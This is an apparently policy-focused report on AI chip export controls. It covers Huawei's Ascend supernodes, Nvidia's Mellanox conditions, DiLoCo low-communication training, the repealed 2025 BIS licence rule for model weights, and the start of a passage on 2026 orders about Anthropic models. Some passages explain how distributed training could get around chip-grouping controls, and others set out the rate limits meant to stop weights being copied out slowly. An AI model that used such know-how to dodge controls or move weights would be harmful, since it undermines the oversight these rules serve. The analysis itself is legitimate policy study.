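There is less evidence on training. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, at about 50% utilisation. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's. It used ordinary eight-chip servers, without a supernode. A mixture-of-experts version with 718 billion weights reached only 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips, which fits the general rule that mixture-of-experts models strain a network more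 than dense models do. In January 2026 the Beijing developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on Ascend chips.

Most leading Chinese developers have not followed. As of December 2026, Chinese AI firms still train their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026). They may change, as *China AI compute race enters supernode era with Huawei Atlas 950* (Li, 2026) describes cloud providers and model developers looking for domestic supernodes to meet growing demand. But a developer that switches has to rewrite software it tuned for Nvidia chips over many years, and Huawei's measurements don't include the work that takes.

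### The Atlas 950 and its successor

Huawei's next-generation Atlas 950 supernode can join up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. The version that Huawei prepared for a conference in October 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, with 2 exaflops (2,000 petaflops) of 4-bit arithmetic, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). The article also credits Huawei's link protocol, Lingqu, with cutting the delay at each hop from 2 microseconds to 200 nanoseconds and providing 15 times the bandwidth of "traditional network protocols", though the bandwidth figure means little without knowing which protocol Huawei used for comparison.

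Huawei's 1,024-chip system fills 16 cabinets and performs two exaflops, somewhat less than a single Nvidia Rubin rack. By Nvidia's launch figures, a Rubin chip performs 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic in training, so a 72-chip rack performs about 2.5 exaflops. Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, calls the Huawei system several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144, an earlier name for the Rubin rack. This comparison seems to mix up two sizes of machine, because when Huawei announced the Atlas 950 in 2025, it claimed 6.7 times the rack's computing power for the full 8,192-chip version.

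Huawei has announced a supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, which are due in 2027. It would have 8 exaflops of 8-bit arithmetic and a petabyte (1,000 TB) of memory (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). That is about 2 petaflops per chip, compared with about 17.5 for Rubin, so six or seven Rubin racks would match the supernode's computing speed. Huawei intends it for training and serving models with up to 10 trillion weights, according to *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026).

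The Ascend 960 system also replaces plug-in optical modules with near-packaged optics, which sit on the circuit board beside the chip. Electrical signals then travel only a few centimetres before becoming light, which wastes less power. TechNode reports Huawei's claim that 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 modules of 800 gigabits each and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 14 watts per module, nearly all the power that many such modules use. Perhaps Huawei compared its units with a power-hungry model, or counted cooling. Because Huawei's chips lag, it has to build very large networks, which gives it a strong reason to become good at optics.

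Huawei's cloud division opened an Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China on 30 November 2026 (TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026)). BIS had warned in May 2025 that anyone who uses Ascend 910-series chips risks breaking General Prohibition Ten, because the chips' makers probably needed US licences that they did not have. It is less clear how far that warning extends to customers who only rent time on newer chips.

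### Switches, optical modules and what China still lacks

Other Chinese companies are building scale-up networks. Alibaba showed a 128-chip rack in September 2025, and Baidu announced systems with 256 and 512 of its Kunlun chips two months later. The supercomputer maker Sugon has shown a single rack with 640 accelerators. Huawei has published the specification of its link protocol so that other manufacturers can build compatible parts.

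Switch chips for ordinary data-centre networks are harder. Centec, a Chinese designer on the Entity List, has a chip that carries 25.6 terabits per second each way, the same as the 64-port InfiniBand switch in the H100 generation. The fastest American switch chips now carry 102.4. A buyer can make up for slower switches by using more of them, but with one 1.6-terabit port per accelerator, two layers of 25.6-terabit switches connect only 128 accelerators at full speed, compared with 2,048 for two layers of 102.4-terabit switches. Larger clusters need extra layers, each of which adds delay, cables and parts that can fail.

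In optical modules, by contrast, other countries depend on China. Chinese manufacturers supply nearly two-thirds of the world's units and take about 60% of the revenue from modules for data centres, according to Counterpoint Research. Cignal AI (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of the largest of these manufacturers, Innolight, at more than $5 billion, ahead of China's Eoptolink and America's Coherent. It also counts over 42 million modules of 400 gigabits per second or faster shipped worldwide that year. A thousand CloudMatrix systems need about 6.9 million modules, a large order that Chinese factories can fill.

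American data centres buy from the same factories. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *Hidden China risks are emerging in America’s multibillion-dollar AI data center boom* (2026), judged that Western manufacturers could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. The United States has some leverage further up the supply chain, because many fast modules need indium phosphide lasers and the leading supplier is the American company Lumentum. But TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand for these lasers exceeded Lumentum's capacity by about 30% in 2025. If Washington withheld the lasers from Innolight, American cloud companies would be among the first to run short of modules.

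Memory is a more serious gap. BIS has required licences for high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, and Huawei responded by announcing memory of its own. The faster version of the Ascend 950 reads memory at 4 TB/s, compared with 22 TB/s for Rubin. A supernode can partly compensate by joining more chips, which adds memory bandwidth as well as computing power, but each added chip needs its own stacks of the scarce memory.

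The number of chips matters most. TechNode reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes with Ascend 910C chips by September 2026. If each has 384 chips, together they have more than 384,000 chips and can perform about 300 exaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, as much as 1,700 GB200 racks. Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that large cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 such racks a week.

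Even this total may overstate what China can manufacture. A thousand supernodes contain about 768,000 dies, and CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies before discovering that its customer was acting for Huawei. Chinese foundries may therefore have made only some of the dies in those machines, or conceivably none. A limit on American switches would have little effect on a developer that has Huawei's supernodes, but most Chinese developers struggle to get enough of them.

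### The Mellanox conditions and the case against Nvidia

China also has a legal claim on American interconnect. Nvidia's roughly $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, the InfiniBand maker, needed approval from China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which granted it in April 2020 with seven conditions. Two are confidential, and the other five concern bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information (EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026)). The supply condition requires Nvidia to keep serving Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. The interoperability condition requires it to keep its products compatible with rival hardware, so it cannot make Mellanox equipment work only with its own accelerators.

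US export controls make the supply condition hard to meet. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and published a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had broken competition law by breaching the conditions. It said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025).

In an August 2026 filing, Nvidia said that export controls had obliged it to offer China "degraded products", and that SAMR regarded this as unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. It listed fines, limits on its business in China and orders about its networking products among the possible outcomes of the finding. If Nvidia's account is right, it could not have satisfied both governments. By the same reasoning, if BIS required licences for InfiniBand switches, every licence it refused would give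 SAMR another ground for complaint.

Beijing's wish for continued supply has limits. The filing also says that the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H20 after Washington began granting licences for it in August 2025, and of the H200 from February 2026. Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of the H200s that its licences allowed, and they made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Chinese authorities are therefore discouraging customers from buying better products, even though another arm of the state accuses Nvidia of selling them inferior ones. The restrictions also reduce SAMR's leverage, because Nvidia has little data-centre business left to lose in China, although it still sells gaming and workstation chips there.

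Stan reported on 3 December 2026 that SAMR had still not published a final decision. Nvidia became eligible in April to ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but they remain in force until SAMR formally removes them.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, said on 2 December that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had revealed a secret agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" as a condition of the purchase (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Moolenaar did not identify the technology, and Reuters could not establish whether the agreement was one of SAMR's two confidential conditions. Teter had spoken under oath in a closed interview, and two House committees released the transcript on 7 December (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*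 (2026)). If the agreement covers switches or adapters, it directly affects US controls, because a switch made and shipped outside the United States is harder to bring under the EAR.

### How DiLoCo works

A developer can also reduce its need for links by changing the training method. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model exchanges gradients at every step. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this far less often in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. It divides the chips into groups, typically one per site, and each group holds a full copy of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a later Google team, sets out the procedure:

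1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for *H* steps, for example 500. Chips within the site exchange data as usual, but nothing leaves the site.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result shows how far, and in which direction, its training has moved the model.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
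5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights, and all the sites continue from the result.

For *M* sites, with θ for the weights, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × sum over all sites of (θ at the start − θ after *H* steps)

The second optimiser treats Δ like an ordinary gradient. Simply subtracting Δ from the old weights would give the plain average of all the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding a form of momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. Movement in directions the sites agree on round after round builds up, while movement in directions they disagree on tends to cancel out.

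With *H* = 500, the number of exchanges falls 500-fold. If a 70-billion-weight model is trained at two sites with 20-second steps, ordinary training requires each site to send 140 GB of gradients every step. That takes a connection of at least 56 gigabits per second, even if the transfer overlaps with the whole step. With DiLoCo, each site sends 140 GB once every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. This averages 0.11 gigabits per second, which a good household connection can handle.

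The average is slightly misleading, though, because the sites send all the data at once. On a line of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes, and if the chips wait for it, they are idle a tenth of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, splits the model into pieces and exchanges them in turn. With 50 pieces, the sites in this example send one piece of 2.8 GB every ten steps. Each piece takes 22 seconds on the same line, and training continues during the transfer. The update arrives a step or two late, which hardly affects the model.

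#### Sites that do not wait for each other

In both of these versions, the sites must still keep pace with one another, so one broken site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this constraint by letting each site train at its own speed and send pieces of its model to a central program. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, the program waits briefly for others if there is time to spare, then combines what it has and sends out the result. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens since the last exchange. A site that has dropped out picks up the current weights when it returns.

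The Google team mainly wanted to cope with chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure about every 13 seconds. The team simulated failures at this scale but physically used only thousands of chips. In the simulation, a conventional run that could continue on its remaining chips after each failure did useful work only 40% of the time. Splitting the run into 16 independent groups of chips raised this to 86%.

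For a Chinese developer, the ability to train on chips of different speeds may matter more than the simulations of millions of chips. The developer could in principle combine a data centre of Ascend chips with one of older Nvidia chips, since neither would have to wait for the other at every step. The two kinds of chip would still need separate software, and small differences in their arithmetic might cause trouble when the program merges the weights.

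### The largest runs so far

| Run | Weights | Where the chips were | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | Up to 400 million | Eight groups in the main test | Every 500 steps |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers on three continents | Every 100 steps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, on links of 2–5 gigabits per second | One piece at a time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Independent participants on the internet | Every 30 steps, heavily compressed |

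In the original experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight groups worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The start-up Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, using rented and donated servers with eight H100s each. The chips were computing 96% of the time when all the servers were in the United States and 83% when they were spread over three continents. Covenant-72B, which used a related method called SparseLoCo, is the largest of the four models and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

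It is harder to establish how much quality these methods lose. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports performance comparable to ordinary data parallelism for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Its comparison is the most useful because the team trained models both ways. Nobody trained a conventional version of INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, so their developers could compare them only with other companies' models, which differ in data and many other respects.

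*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of computing, the final model gets worse as the number of groups or local steps increases, although DiLoCo can beat ordinary training when there are only a few groups. The likely reason for the decline is that the groups' weights diverge more the longer they train apart, and averaging several good models does not necessarily produce a good one. Another Google team reported in 2025 that this penalty shrinks as models grow, in tests with up to 10 billion weights. That is encouraging for anyone planning a larger run, but applying the result to larger models is an extrapolation.

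The runs are also small by current standards. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than a twentieth of Pangu Ultra's. A large company with good private fibre between its data centres could probably do much larger runs, because it would not have to rely on household connections or on strangers who leave halfway through.

### The links that DiLoCo leaves alone

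DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Each group of chips still has to hold a whole copy, along with its gradients and running averages, and the chips that share a copy need fast links to exchange data at every layer of every training step. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, a conventional setup needs about 10.7 TB of memory, or more than 130 H100s, before it processes any text.

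In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with every layer split across chips, DiLoCo with 500 local steps cuts gradient traffic from 140 GB to an average of 0.28 GB per step, but it does not reduce the 340 GB of activations. Gradient traffic was also easier to overlap with computation than activation traffic, so a developer with slow NVLink gains almost nothing from DiLoCo.

The start-up Pluralis reported in 2025 that it could split a model's layers between chips linked by internet connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, by compressing the activations about a hundredfold. It used models with a few billion weights, and its method applies to pipeline parallelism, which sends the least data of the common ways of splitting a model. Tensor and expert parallelism are still not feasible over such slow connections.

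In practice the Chinese hardware and the new methods fit together well. One CloudMatrix supernode has 49 TB of accelerator memory, enough for several copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and its internal network can carry the heavy traffic. A developer could treat supernodes in different cities as DiLoCo sites and connect them with ordinary leased fibre. It would then need no American switches at all, and no single site with enough power for the whole run. (Whether US rules count linked sites as one data centre is a separate question, which the rule of November 2026 addresses.)

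DiLoCo is a weaker way around the "fixed set" proposal, which would lock each exported chip into a small group. Each group of 72 chips could hold a copy of a medium-sized model and exchange changes to its weights with other groups over the slow outside connection. But 2,048 chips make 28 such groups, and 100,000 make nearly 1,400, whereas INTELLECT-1 was never trained on more than 14 servers at once. Since the quality penalty grows with the number of groups, such a lock would probably still make a large training run much less effective, even if it did not prevent one.

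## The 2025 licence requirement for model weights

A developer without enough chips or fast links to train a leading model can still run one if it obtains somebody else's weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to prevent this with entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

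### Why BIS joined weights to the chip rules

The chip rules limit access to computing power, and a model's weights hold the result of using that power. The rest of a model is easier to obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule that developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and that a competitor can reconstruct much of what they don't publish. Without the trained weights, however, the program produces meaningless output.

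The licence requirement began at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 396 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days for a run of that size. Renting them at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed would cost about $140 million. If the resulting model has a trillion weights at 8 bits each, the file is 1 terabyte, and sending a copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes.

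Thirteen H100s have enough memory to run the copied model. Two standard eight-chip servers have sixteen, which leaves some memory for users' text. Two servers would be enough for a weapons laboratory or a team of hackers, but not for a service with millions of customers.

BIS had two further concerns. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals more easily than someone who can only send the model questions. A leak of weights is also permanent because the file can be copied any number of times, while a smuggled chip remains a single chip and eventually fails.

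The weights control also supported the chip limits in the same rule. In countries other than 18 close partners and those under arms embargoes, such as China, a buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS would normally approve licences for more until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached about 50,000. Data-centre operators that passed a security review could import more, up to a limit that would rise to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027. BIS set that limit to keep these operators about a year behind the clusters used for the most advanced models. A company that imported finished weights would have avoided that delay.

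### Which models the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are all the values a model learns in training, including its weights. The count included fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but not data collection. For a model that uses every weight for each token, a technical note gave the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights reached the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it could be much larger without reaching the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

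BIS said it set the threshold so high because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers had models of similar quality, so controlling those weights would have achieved little. It conceded that some smaller models had "concerning capabilities", but expected the next generation to be markedly more dangerous.

The entry included rules to stop developers from staying under the threshold by training a small model on text generated by a large one. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A student model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations on text from a closed teacher that took 2 × 10²⁶ would therefore have been controlled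 under 4E091. A developer that used another company's model as the teacher would have had trouble calculating the total, because companies rarely disclose how much computing their models took.

#### Open models and models behind them

The entry did not cover published weights, whatever the size of the model. Developers could also train an open model further and keep the result closed, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure described below, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry was binding.) A company with 1,000 H100s would have needed two years to reach that limit, so ordinary fine-tuning stayed within it.

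The remaining exemption was for closed models that were no better than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert the weights of a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. Eligibility depended on the number of training operations rather than a direct comparison of the two models' abilities. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a range of common benchmarks.

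This wording made the exemption narrower than its purpose. If matching the best open model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the exemption would have freed no additional models, because every closed model below that figure was already under the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model worse than the open one would still have needed a licence. The exemption would have had an effect only once matching the best open model took more than 10²⁶ operations, and in January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with that many.

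An exporter also had to estimate how much computation a hypothetical training run would require. It could rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporting the weights of a model that met the test required a licence for every destination. BIS exempted most transfers within a group of 19: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union. A company headquartered in one of these places could receive weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided that it stored them securely. An American company could thus have kept a copy in its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would have needed one to give a copy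 to a Singaporean company.

BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the 19. The rule's introduction described this as the policy for every application, but the binding text limited it to those recipients.

The EAR can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Applying this rule to weights would have caused trouble for American laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers, so BIS exempted the permanent staff of companies based in the 19. BIS also placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so foreign customers could still use models whose weights they were not allowed to have.

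#### Secure storage

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), available in full in the online archive AGORA, set demanding storage conditions. A site had to meet the security level that the US government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. People who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could not enter unescorted.

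The conditions also addressed slow theft over the network. The operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to them. Any connection fast enough to transfer all the weights out within six months could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

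Transferring a 1-terabyte model over six months takes an average rate of about 63 kilobytes per second. A service sending each user 100 tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, would reach that rate with 160 simultaneous users. Almost every commercial service would therefore have had to meet the stricter condition. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with these storage requirements.

The security conditions, however, applied only to copies that left the country under the exception. An American company that kept its weights in California was not exporting them and could protect them with as much or as little security as it chose, so the conditions did not cover the original copy of a model developed in the United States.

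### Weights trained abroad, and the warning to cloud companies

Because a developer might have avoided the licence requirement by training outside the United States, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data centre as a "plant" and the chips in it as major components. Any 4E091 weights produced with advanced chips subject to the EAR were also subject to the EAR, even if the training was finished on uncontrolled hardware.

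A Singaporean company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Singapore would have needed a US licence to sell a copy to another Singaporean company, even if no American had worked on the model. The chips did not have to be American brands either. BIS has taken the view that Huawei's Ascend chips probably fall under US rules, so weights trained on them might also have been covered, though few Huawei customers would probably have applied for a licence.

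Renting out computing is not an export, and a cloud provider that trains a model inside the United States for a customer's American subsidiary exports nothing when it hands over the weights. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent abroad. BIS added this case to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that an exporter must look into. A provider asked to help train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the 19 countries was expected to find out whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

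Foreign data centres faced a stricter condition. To receive chips under the exception for the 19 countries, their owners had to certify that they would not rent the chips out to train 4E091 models for companies based elsewhere without BIS's agreement.

### One model through the tests

Suppose a company in California trains a closed model with a trillion weights on 34 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and matching the best open model would take 5 × 10²⁵. The model is over the threshold, and none of the exemptions applies while its weights stay unpublished. What the company could do with it under the 2025 rule depended on the transfer:

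| What the company does | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights in California | No export, so no licence |
| Lets a Chinese researcher on its permanent staff there work on them | No licence |
| Copies them to its own data centre in Ireland or Singapore | No licence if the site meets the storage conditions |
| Gives a copy to a Polish bank in Warsaw | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
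| Gives a copy to the same bank's London branch | The same, because the parent is Polish |
| Copies them to its own office in Shanghai | Licence, but no presumption of denial in the binding text |
| Answers questions from users in Warsaw over the internet | No new requirement |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Outside the control |

BIS probably did not intend the Shanghai result. The introduction to the rule described a presumption of denial for all destinations outside the 19, but the regulation tied the presumption to the location of the recipient's headquarters, which in this case is California. BIS could still have refused the licence.

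### Computing power as a measure of danger

BIS defended the operation count as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. For a given design, more computing generally produces a better model. The count also lets developers tell in advance whether they will need a licence, because they set a computing budget before training. They find out what a model can do only after training it.

However, researchers keep finding designs that achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and DeepSeek-V3 showed how capable a model could be with a thirtieth of the threshold. The operation count also doesn't reflect what a model is for. One of BIS's own examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Training such a specialised model could well take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the model would have needed no licence under 4E091.

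The count seems defensible as a first filter. It picked out a small number of expensive models that deserved a closer look, and companies could easily work out whether their models were among them. It is a weaker basis for presuming that an application should fail, because the presumption applied regardless of what a model could do.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as hardware improves. The run that takes 290 days on 10,000 H100s takes 29 days on 100,000. BIS wrote that it would consider better measures as they became available, but the entry's only built-in adjustment was the one linked to open models.

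### Enforcing a limit on files

The 4E091 control had little chance of catching illegal transfers in progress, if that was its purpose. Customs officers can open a crate of servers, but encrypted weights crossing a network look like any other data.

The rule could still have influenced companies that obey the law, and in 2025 only a few companies could train models of this size. A licence requirement affects where they store copies of the weights, which customers may hold one, and how much they spend on protecting it. Large training runs are also much easier to notice than file transfers. A cloud provider cannot overlook a customer that occupies 10,000 H100s for most of a year, so the warning to cloud companies was probably one of the more enforceable parts of the rule.

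Tech Policy Press published an argument that broad restrictions can backfire by pushing work into other jurisdictions, weakening the incentive to comply and making it harder to see where models go. The foreign direct product rule addressed part of this problem, since a developer could not escape the controls by moving its Nvidia chips to another country. But it also gave foreign developers a new reason to prefer chips that Washington did not control. Few good alternatives existed in 2025, so the disadvantage to the United States would have grown as they improved.

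### Allies and open models

The list of 19 left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. BIS had chosen places whose governments guarded against diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests. Governments left off the list could reasonably read it as a ranking of how much Washington trusted them. The same Tech Policy Press article warned that allies who found US policy protectionist or unpredictable might begin building AI without the United States.

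BIS replied that foreign customers could use the models without holding the weights. This was a better answer than it may appear, because the exception would have let an American company run its model from its own data centre in Warsaw, so a Polish bank's data would not have had to leave Poland. However, the bank would have depended on a supplier that could withdraw the service, and on a government that could order the supplier to withdraw it.

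A commentary in Lawfare (2026) disputes the assumption that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by keeping its best models from rivals. That criticism applies only partly to 4E091, because BIS justified it mainly by the risk of weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and a control can make weapons harder to build even if American companies lose money.

Other critics thought the control was too weak, because the exemption for open models left an obvious gap. The Californian company could not give the Polish bank a copy without a licence it would probably not get, but it could lawfully publish the weights, which would make them available to everyone, including the Chinese army. BIS defended the exemption by arguing that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Independent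 researchers use open models to study safety, and small companies build products on them, such as translation software for languages that large developers neglect.

An article in Just Security argues that a licence requirement for open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one. It says these checks would destroy the openness that makes such models useful, without doing much to reduce foreign risks.

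The control could delay the spread of a given level of ability only until someone published an equivalent model. If anyone, including a Chinese developer, had published a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that model took to match would have become exempt. BIS accepted this as the logical consequence of its reasoning.

### Eighteen months on the books

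Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed its enforcement staff in May 2025 to disregard the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS issued guidance at the same time on diversion, Chinese AI chips and the supply of advanced chips for training AI models.

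From 15 May 2025 the EAR required a licence for 4E091 weights, but BIS had announced that it would take no action against anyone who exported them without one. The announcement did not repeal the requirement, so an exporter without a licence was relying on a promise that a later administration might have withdrawn. The law firm Pillsbury says companies were left to make "risk-based decisions".

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and had taken no final action. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, accepted that argument for the planned repeal but rejected it for the order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The order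 applied to everyone the rule covered, and Commerce had described no further step that might change it. GAO therefore found that the order was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

BIS was slow to issue a replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In its regulatory agenda, the department had described the project as repealing parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and setting up a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI abroad.

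The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the requirement in its rule on remote access, published on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster list 4E091 among the provisions the rule removed, together with several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and its foreign direct product rule for chips still applies worldwide. The separate foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it now covers nothing.

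### What no longer needs a licence

Since November 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List has covered model weights on the basis of the computing used to train them. The Californian company in the example above can now give the Polish bank a copy without a licence. It can also store copies anywhere outside the embargoed countries, with no security conditions under this rule. A Singaporean company that trains on Nvidia chips can sell its weights to a neighbour. Most ordinary commercial customers in China can also receive weights without a licence, because a file that matches no entry on the list usually doesn't need one for export there.

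Other parts of the EAR still apply. A supplier needs a licence to send weights that are subject to the regulations to most Chinese companies on the Entity List, and the rules on military and weapons-related uses cover software and technology as well as hardware. The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips attaches conditions to some weights trained on them. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes it doing this to Anthropic in June. These rules depend on the recipient, the use, a chip licence or an individual order, and none is a general control on the most capable models.

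### Proposals since the repeal began

Several proposals in Congress in 2026 would give the government power over dangerous models. A House bill of July would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These powers would depend on the danger a particular model posed. A government might use them to stop a model from being sold abroad, but they are not described as export licences like those required under 4E091, and a model judged safe could presumably be exported anywhere.

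The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of models before release.

BIS could bring back a weights control without a new law. It created 4E091 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allowed it to act without first publishing a proposal for comment, and it could create a similar entry the same way. A court challenge might follow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. The question would be most pressing for a control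 on open models, since it would restrict publishing. The 2025 rule largely avoided the question by not controlling published weights.

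## The 2026 orders on Anthropic's models, and capability that moves without a licence

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted particular AI models for the first time. The licence requirement for weights was still in the regulations but unenforced. The department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. The order covered even sending the models questions over the internet, which the 2025 rule had not restricted. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days.

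A model's abilities can also reach other countries without a licensed export. Developers publish weights, competitors train their own models on another model's answers, and thieves may copy weights.

### The three letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

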